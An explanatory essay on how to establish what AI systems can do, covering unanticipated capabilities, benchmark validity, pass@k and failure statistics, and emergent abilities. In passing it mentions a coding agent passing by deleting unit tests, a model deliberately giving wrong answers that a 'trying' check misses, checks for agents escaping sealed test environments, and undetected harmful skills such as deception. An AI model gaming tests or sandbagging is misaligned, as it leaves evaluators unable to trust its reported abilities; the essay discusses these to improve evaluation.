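# Determining what an AI system can do, including capabilities its designers did not intend or anticipate

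## What a capability is, and why designers can miss some

General-purpose AI systems are programs that can carry out many kinds of task, such as translating, answering questions and writing software. Their developers train them on broad data without first listing what the finished system should be able to do, so they have no complete list of its abilities afterwards. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, to continue text. After the release, its developers learned from a user's Twitter post that it could also build web pages.

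Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded its rival Anthropic, told this story on stage at a conference on 14 February 2023. De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023) reported it three days later in the Washington Post, in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, which The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The report paraphrases Amodei as saying that OpenAI had noticed some unanticipated abilities during training, including speaking Italian and coding in Python, but heard about the websites only from the tweet. It quotes him directly on the general lesson, that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before some abilities come to light, and on his worry that a company could build a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

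The Washington Post did not name the user, who was probably Sharif Shameem. In July 2020, Shameem announced that he had used GPT-3 to build a layout generator that writes the code for a page from a description in English. Business Insider reported that he had also trained his tool on code samples from sites such as GitHub, so it is unclear how much of the skill GPT-3 already had. Another user's post, Duman's *Having gpt-3 write some css for me*, is clearer evidence on this point because it shows the model writing style code for web pages without any examples to copy.

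Amodei's "million people" is a figure of speech, since nobody counted how many users it took, but early users did try far more things than a development team could. The newsletter article *Generation Text* listed business memos, blog posts and computer code among the first testers' results, and the essayist Gwern collected dozens of other uses, including film summaries in emoji. Some discoveries took much longer. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Well after OpenAI had finished developing GPT-3, researchers found that it could do this.

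### How training produces skills that nobody specified

Developers build a model like GPT-3 in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes in detail. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text or other data and predicts what comes next. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts influence one another. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material. They may show it worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

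After training, a user steers the model with a prompt, the text it receives as input. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, but it can make the same model translate text or write code. Developers can also place the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python*, an article in The Decoder, describes an early, very simple scaffold. The researcher Sergey Karayev wrote a prompt that made GPT-3 phrase its answers as small Python programs, and connected the model to an interpreter that ran them. The combination could do exact arithmetic and request data from online services.

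The training text contains Python and Italian, though the pretraining objective doesn't specify either. A model cannot reliably predict the next symbol of a Python file without picking up regularities of the language. Amodei told the venture capital firm a16z that predicting the next word is a very rich objective, but that GPT-3's Python programming still "really surprised" him.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers, working at OpenAI, wrote 164 short programming problems, called HumanEval, and scored each answer by running it against unit tests, small automatic checks of whether a program does what it should. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model of the same size fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of public Python code, solved 28.8% at the first attempt.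 GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI that was half that size and whose training text was 8% code from GitHub, solved 11.4%. Coding skill rose with the share of code in the training data, although GPT-J also differed from the OpenAI models in other ways.

Reinforcement learning specifies even less about how a system will do its task, because a reward scores the outcome and not the method. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which trained systems surprised the researchers who built them. One concerns AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study. David Silver, who worked on the program, explains that the system tries variations,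 keeps what wins, and builds the next variation on top. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't measure how common such surprises are, but it does show that the mechanism operates well beyond language models.

Rewarding a model on varied tasks can also produce capabilities its designers did not intend, because skills learned for one purpose carry over to others. A model that has learned to trace a fault through a large program to repair it has most of the skills it needs to exploit that fault.

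Developers can partly forecast how a model will improve as it grows. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's average prediction error fell along a smooth curve as the model got larger. It is much harder to predict when a model will gain a particular skill. Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared this to weather, where forecasters can predict the averages but not a given day. A skill is called an emergent capability if smaller models perform near chance at it and larger models clearly have it.

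### Capability, performance and propensity

Bengio and colleagues define a capability as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter. "GPT-3 can program" is too vague to test because it specifies neither the conditions nor the programming task. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions but scored 0% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A testable claim specifies the task, the conditions, the resources allowed and the success rate.

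Codex shows how much the resources matter. Chen and colleagues had the model write n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that passed the tests. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the final score is the average over all problems. If 10 of the 200 programs for a problem pass, the model's success rate on it is 5% with one attempt and over 99.9% with a hundred. Across HumanEval, Codex's success rate was 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Both numbers describe the same model. The higher one is relevant to a user who can generate a hundred programs and use unit tests to find one that works, and the lower one to a user who has no way to check the answers.

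Performance is what a system did on a particular test, often a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). GPT-3's 0% is a performance. To draw a conclusion about capability from it, a tester has to argue that the prompts and tools brought out the best the model could do (elicitation) and that the test measures the ability it is said to measure (construct validity). The second argument is often missing. Keller, Steed and Bergman note in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers and researchers often claim "mathematical reasoning" when their benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems.

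Some researchers, including Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "capability" to mean a hidden property of a system that explains its success across many tasks. That paper starts from the standard model, in which a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. This probability is one half when θ = b, and it always rises with ability. The approach is attractive because an estimate of θ should help predict success on tasks the system has not yet faced, whereas a benchmark score covers only one mixture of tasks.

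Propensity is what a system tends to do among the things it can do. A stronger tendency does not always improve performance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless system picks the third and an overcautious one picks the first, so both can fail the item even if they can do the arithmetic.

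Propensities can distort capability tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs trained to predict models' successes. One used the demands of each task, and the other also used estimates of the models' propensities. The extra information made a difference on question sets where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage, because some models tend to answer without knowing. A low score on such a set may come from a habit of guessing as much as from poor reading. Refusals also distort scores, since a model that declines a task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it.

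A tester also has to say whether a result concerns a model or a system. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model plus everything around it. Bengio and colleagues use GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since it combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The surrounding parts can add abilities, as Karayev's interpreter did, or block them. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the general release, has safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A tester who sees Fable 5.1 refuse a hacking task is therefore observing its safeguards, and learns very little about whether the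 model could do the task.

### Intended and anticipated capabilities

An unintended capability is one the designers did not aim to produce, and an unanticipated capability is one they did not expect before somebody observed it. Designers can foresee a capability without aiming for it, and they can be surprised when a system gains one they were aiming for, though people often confuse the two terms.

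| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Codex writing short Python functions (2021) | AlphaGo's "Move 37" (2016) |
| **Unintended** | Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software (2026) | GPT-3 building web pages (2020) |

Codex is the simple case. Chen and colleagues predicted that a GPT model specialised for code would do well at programming, then trained one and measured its performance.

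AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its designers wanted strong play, but they did not expect a move that broke a convention players learn as children. Silver recalls that some onlookers took it for an operator's mistake. Whether this counts as an unanticipated capability depends on how narrowly one describes the skill, since the designers anticipated that AlphaGo would play Go very well but not that it would play this way.

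Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model from April 2026. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its hacking skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But the possibility was not a surprise. Amodei had named cyberattacks as a worry three years earlier, and Anthropic (2026) reports in the model's system card tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Whether the skill was "unintended" is arguable, because finding flaws is part of being good at coding.

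The same model raises the awkward case of an intended ability that turns out far stronger than expected. Anthropic meant Mythos Preview to be better at coding than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. It limited access to selected organisations so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own software. A table of named skills can't record this kind of surprise, but the definition of capability covers it because it includes a success rate. Designers may anticipate that a model will exploit some software flaws, but not that it will exploit most of those it encounters. Showing that they were surprised requires a forecast written down before the test, because the developer may have expected a leap over the previous model.

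The table describes what designers intended and anticipated at a given moment, so a capability's place in it can change. GPT-3's ability to code was accidental, but coding was the purpose of Codex a year later. Web design was no longer unanticipated once someone had posted about it. The bottom right cell can therefore include only surprises that someone has already found.

Risk managers face the same limit. In the Map function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation identifies the risks of an AI system in the context where people will use it. In the Measure function, the organisation assesses the risks it has identified.

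Determining what a system can do therefore means finding out whether it can do a given task, what else it can do, and how much the tests have missed. For GPT-3, HumanEval measured whether the model could do one kind of programming, and users discovered some of what else it could do by playing with it, but nobody has a figure for how much the tests have missed.

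## What a passed or failed test shows

Codex's passes on HumanEval show that it can solve some of the problems, because it did. The zero scored by the GPT model without the extra code training is weaker evidence that it cannot, since a better prompt or more attempts might have produced a success. The argument behind this asymmetry has three steps:

1. A system that completes a task under certain conditions can do that task under those conditions.
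2. A system that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have faced a broken test, a poor prompt or a tight limit on computing time, or had too few attempts.
3. A failure therefore shows inability only if the tester has ruled out those other explanations.

The asymmetry comes from the meaning of "can". A system can do a task if at least one permitted combination of prompt and tools works, so a single success proves that it can. Proving that it cannot would require showing that every combination fails, including those nobody tried. The asymmetry shrinks as the claim gets narrower. If the claim covers only one exact prompt and one fixed set of tools, the tester only has to estimate a success rate, and passes and failures count equally towards that estimate.

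*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the more even-handed position that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not disprove it. The disagreement is mostly about how broad a claim the result supports. If a model correctly answers one question about a character's false belief, this shows that it can answer that question, provided the pass was genuine. The same pass is only a small part of the evidence for the much larger claim that the model can work out what people believe in general.

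### Passes that are not successes

A benchmark is contaminated if the model's training data included its questions or answers. The model can then repeat an answer without working it out. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *TheoPhysEval* by collecting 50 research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, all with answers that were not public. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors changed the parameters of a calculation they had already published, so that a solver would have to find the original, rebuild it and adapt it. The researchers still couldn't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

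What counts as contamination depends on the claim being tested. The best agent solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without, though many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of that literature. Physicists also remember formulas, so this does not undermine the claim that the agent can do such calculations, but memorising the answers to the test questions would.

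A system can also pass by cheating, as when a coding agent with permission to edit the unit tests deletes them. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the agent did as well as its final answer. Chandra and colleagues ran an automated check of the records of the agents without web access and found no sign that any had broken out of its sealed environment.

A correct answer can also be luck, since guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors for problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. This cannot rule out luck entirely, because a program that printed random characters would eventually print a correct proof. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets a minimum probability of success, δ, below which a correct answer does not count as a stable capability. Choosing δ is a matter of judgement,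 which is one reason to state the success rate in any claim about capability.

A correct answer can also come from an invalid derivation, which is the premise of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 theoretical physics problems. A pass on TheoPhysEval is therefore good evidence that an agent can get the right final answer, but weaker evidence that it can write a sound derivation.

### Failures that belong to the test

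The top agent on TheoPhysEval was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, a coding tool that shares its name with the 2021 model. It failed only one problem, which asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. That problem relies partly on a play on the terms in the question, and none of the five agents solved it. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's.

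Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists, most of them at Yale University, reviewed 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or the answer key and 95 to the grading, leaving 19 real errors by the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave the equal value √6P/18, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and awarded zero. Another question did not specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

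The corrected scores can be misleading. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so any undeserved passes stayed in. They also dropped the faulty questions, which raises a score even if the model answers no more questions correctly. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. The number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the rise came from removing questions. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about condensed matter, is stronger because the physicists reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The model's average on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

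### Competence, performance and trying

Even a sound test may not reveal what a system can do. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish performance from the underlying capacity, which they call competence. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall and to lack only the motor control to act on that expectation.

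Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm an inability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn speech only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar case from computer vision. Nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone checked whether blurred vision, a restricted choice of answers or a mismatched task could explain the result, and concluded that the networks lacked the ability.

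Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without saying that a model "knows" anything. For them it is the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe several things that can hide it:

- **Extra demands in the task.** Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English requires it to make an explicit judgement about grammar. Researchers often get better results by checking which sentence the model assigns the higher probability.
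- **Too little computation.** A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed with chain-of-thought reasoning.
- **Interference inside the model.** Small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general method while memorised answers still get in its way.

TheoPhysEval contains an example of a resource limit. With web access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and gave no valid answer, but it solved the problem without web access.

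One objection to this kind of reasoning is that it can excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe such a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. Language models did well with the normal alphabet and worse when researchers shuffled it. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly without tools. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes looking for the best explanation in such cases. After a failed test, it is reasonable to keep claiming that a model has the ability only if some other explanation of the failure is more plausible than a lack of the ability.

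A tester can often check whether a suspected obstacle caused a failure by removing it. If a model solves the shuffled analogies once it has a counting tool, counting was the problem. The definition of capability used here also reduces the disagreement, because under it a model may be able to solve these analogies with a counting tool but not without one.

The conditional account of capability makes this reasoning part of the definition. In an earlier version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Hume, a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Philosophers have adapted this to machine learning, so that a model can do a task if, under some set of prompts, tools and settings, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

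A model is "trying" here if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task, which requires no intention or effort. A tester can check for this by changing the input. Suppose a model has to pick the earlier of two dates. Its answer should change if the tester changes a year so that the order reverses, but not if the tester only rewords the question. A model that always picks the first date fails this check even if it got the original question right. The tester then sets aside outputs that were not attempts, including refusals, and measures success on the rest.

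This separates "would not" from "could not", but the check is hard to apply to a task like translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output. It can also miss deliberate failure, since a model that works out the right date and then gives the other one responds to the changes just as a model making an honest attempt would. And if a model attempts only the easy items, its success rate on attempts will overstate its ability.

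The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a deeper objection by imagining a man so averse to red sweets that he could not bring himself to choose one. The man would take a red sweet if he chose to, yet he seems unable to take one. A model would be in a similar position if it had been trained so that no prompt could get it to attempt a task. Testers can usefully respond to this objection by stating the conditions of the test, including whether they may retrain the model.

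Another standard counterexample is a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses, even though she has the ability to make it. Requiring that she succeed reliably, rather than every time, handles this case, but testing for reliability takes many attempts. Kearl and Wallace argue that conditional accounts also presuppose the ability to perform basic actions, and so cannot fully explain what ability is. This is a serious problem for a theory of ability, but less so for a tester, who can assume that a language model produces text.

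### How many failures are enough

Suppose a system attempts a task 60 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a system fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.9%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. For n attempts that all fail, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

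A rate of 4.9% sounds low, but it matters how many attempts a user gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues' formula estimates this quantity from a finite number of recorded attempts. With p = 4.9% and k = 100, it is about 99%. A tester who has seen only failures therefore cannot rule out that a user with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that a hundred attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the tester would need about 5,800 attempts, all of them failures. In general, meeting this standard takes about 58 times as many attempts as the user will have.

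These calculations assume that all attempts have the same chance of success and do not affect one another. The first assumption fails when tasks differ in difficulty. If a system solves half of its tasks 10% of the time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 5%. At that average, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, but the true figure for a randomly chosen task is 50%. Ansari and colleagues' results show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected average on the physics questions was 78.7%, which would imply that it solves 99.8% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved 91.4%, because it kept failing the same questions.

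Several attempts can also fail for the same reason. An open-weight model called GLM 5.3 solved 21 of the TheoPhysEval problems with web access and 26 without, although web access should help. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems in which an early sign error spread from one answer to the next, so one mistake counted as several failures. If 60 trials are 12 prompts run five times each, and the five runs always agree, the tester has only 12 independent results and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 22%.

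Attempts may also affect each other when the system is in use. A programmer who sees an error message can do better next time, so later attempts may have a higher chance of success than the formula assumes. An attacker whose first failure triggers an alarm may get no second attempt. The bound also applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used, so 60 failures with a poor prompt are little evidence of how the system would perform with a better one.

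### Why average accuracy is not enough

Two systems with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task every time it tries. For a randomly chosen task, their prospects over five attempts are:

| | Average accuracy | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
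|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **Agent B** | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Agent B is more useful to someone who can check its answers, and more worrying if the task is an attack that needs to work only once. Agent A is better for unsupervised work, since its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, argues that testers should report reliability separately from average accuracy. The researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They measured whether agents got the same result on repeated runs, coped with changed conditions and could predict their own failures, and how much harm those failures did. Many agents coped with server faults but failed when someone reworded the request. Among models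 released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability barely improved. The researchers call these results preliminary because they used few benchmarks and the models are older than today's best.

The asymmetry between passes and failures is reversed for claims about reliability. A single success can show that a system is able to do a task, but showing with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 successes in a row. Errors in the answer key can also make an agent look overconfident when it was rightly confident in a correct answer. When the Princeton University researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures.

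### What the test measures, and where it stops

How far a tester can generalise from a score depends on construct validity, which is how well the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same error four times on one question in Humanity's Last Exam. It correctly found that three diagrams had symmetry factors of 48, 16 and 128, but it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. This error is better evidence of careless reading than of weakness in physics.

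High scores also need scrutiny. TheoPhysEval tests agents on well-defined calculations, but a physicist must also choose a worthwhile problem and turn it into something calculable. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and, as of September 2026, had not fully solved any. These benchmarks therefore show that agents can do most research calculations that a specialist sets, but not that they can do physics research. According to Keller and colleagues, how well such results carry over to other settings is an open question in AI measurement.

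A test also has a limited range. Near the bottom, it can't distinguish a system that is close to succeeding from one that is nowhere near. Near the top, systems of different ability get almost the same score because the test has no harder questions to separate them, which is called a ceiling effect. Scores can differ widely within this range on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many disciplines made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set in *Humanity's Last Exam*. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though some of the gain may come from the tools that the system used.

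The highest score a system can get by answering correctly may be well below 100%, because some questions are faulty. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of the 202 physics questions they tested from Humanity's Last Exam. A flawless physicist would match the answer key on the other 116, or 57%, plus any faulty ones where the key happened to agree. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 47.3% was therefore much closer to the maximum than it looked. A score well above such a maximum would be suspicious, because a system that reproduces the key's wrong answers has probably seen the key.

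Whether a test has reached its ceiling also depends on the system. TheoPhysEval still separates weaker agents, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 problems and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. Astra solved 49, so the test gives only a lower limit on Astra's ability. Even if the problems were a random sample of such calculations, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%, and it does not show how much harder a problem Astra could solve.

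## Emergent capabilities and how far they can be predicted

Developers want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they spend heavily on it, but they can only test models that already exist. Emergent capabilities are hard to forecast because models perform near chance below some scale and clearly succeed above it. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the compute used in training, which grows with both. Chance is 25% on a four-option question and about zero for adding three-digit numbers.

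Emergence is a property of a series of models, while "unintended" and "unanticipated" describe what the designers wanted and expected. A capability can be any one of these without being the others. If a company wants its model to add three-digit numbers, and knows from GPT-3 roughly how large the model must be, the capability is emergent but also intended and anticipated. A chatbot's developers may foresee that it will write spam, which they don't want, and each larger version may do this a little better than the last, which makes the capability unintended but not emergent or unanticipated. If developers hope their translation system will handle a rare language, but expect it to fail for lack of data, its success would be unanticipated even if the quality rises gradually with size.

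### Sudden gains with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) brought the term into wide use with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted published results for several model families against training compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on more than model size.

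Another example of a wrong forecast comes from the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design and training were the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

In the same year, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, contrasted such jumps with the smooth fall in a model's average prediction error, called its loss. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that Ganguli and colleagues also drew a lesson for policy, since a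 developer could release a model without knowing that it had acquired a harmful skill such as deception.

### The dispute over metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score performance. If a task requires 20 correct steps and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^20.

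| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct, out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

If a model's per-step accuracy on a 20-step task rises from 80% to 99%, the average number of correct steps rises steadily from 16 to 19.8, but a tester who counts only completed tasks sees the model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds 0.3 percentage points to the success rate on the whole task, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15.

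Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to the smooth loss curve. If the loss per symbol falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the probability of getting one symbol right is

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^α)

where c and α are constants. The probability of getting m symbols right in a row is p(N)^m = exp(−m(c/N)^α), which stays close to zero for small N and then climbs steeply. The climb requires no sudden change inside the model.

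They supported the argument with three kinds of evidence. First, they rescored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions by counting how many symbols would have to change to make each answer right, instead of using all-or-nothing scoring. The jumps turned into smooth curves. When they used a larger set of questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original scoring. Second, they reviewed the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Third, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

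This evidence shows that a sudden jump in a score doesn't establish a sudden change in the model, but later work has found jumps that the argument doesn't cover. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same data and compared them by loss. On some tests, the models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and this remained true when the researchers used continuous scoring.

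Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because choosing an option is a single step. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues give one in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 5% to 10%, but raises one wrong option from 4% to 12%. It has become better at predicting the right answer but now gets the question wrong. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which follow scale much less closely.

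The most direct challenge comes from experiments that repeat the same training run with different random starting values for the model's weights. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail entirely depending on those values, and larger models are more likely to succeed. The 2026 paper then followed such models through training, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier words to use for that task.

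On this account, a smooth average can hide real jumps. If two runs in ten learn a skill at one model size, five in ten at the next and nine in ten at the largest, the average rises steadily even though no single model improved gradually. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones. If it does, it matters because a company usually trains its largest model only once and gets whichever outcome that run produces.

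### Whether a smooth curve removes the surprise

The 20-step example suggests that a forecaster could avoid surprises by tracking accuracy per step. This works if the forecaster has chosen the task in advance, knows its steps and can measure accuracy on them precisely. A small error in the per-step figure changes the forecast substantially. A forecaster who predicts 95% per step expects the whole task to succeed 36% of the time, but the success rate is 23% if the true figure is 93%, and 54% if it is 97%. The number of steps matters just as much, since 99% per step gives 82% on a 20-step task but only 37% on a 100-step task. These calculations also assume that steps succeed or fail independently, which does not hold for real agents, because an agent that notices a mistake can fix it.

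An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for the person using the model. A program that breaks into a computer is useless if only 19 of its 20 steps work. Partial credit helps to explain how the ability arrived and may help to forecast the next one, but what people can do with the model still changes just as abruptly. Partial credit also doesn't help to find skills that nobody thought to measure.

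### Forecasting from existing models

The most direct way to forecast is to train a series of small models with the same recipe, measure each one, fit a curve and extend it to the planned size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted the success rate on HumanEval problems from models that used at most a thousandth. For the second prediction, it averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which turns a product of many steps into a sum and gives a smoother curve.

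The predictions were good for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems. Small models scored closest to zero on those, so the results provide the least evidence about the cases where emergence is most likely.

The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. The model judges whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome suggests otherwise, as when someone loses a bet with excellent odds. Larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it answered almost every question correctly.

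In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a group of hard BIG-Bench tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. The average is easier to predict because jumps on different tasks happen at different scales and partly cancel out, but a safety team usually wants to know about one particular task.

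Repeated sampling can reveal progress that an ordinary test misses. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues had small models attempt each problem until they succeeded, up to many thousands of times. A success rate of one in ten thousand looks like zero on a normal test, but once measured, it can be used to forecast the performance of larger models. The researchers predicted the coding score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model almost exactly. On some other tasks, performance rose faster than any standard scaling curve allows, even when measured this finely.

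Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for a company's private recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a cheaper method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which uses models that other people have already trained:

1. Collect the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks.
2. Compress each model's scores into a few numbers. Three were enough to account for about 97% of the variation between models.
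3. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that links these numbers to success on the task of interest.
4. Read off the prediction for a stronger model from its own few numbers.

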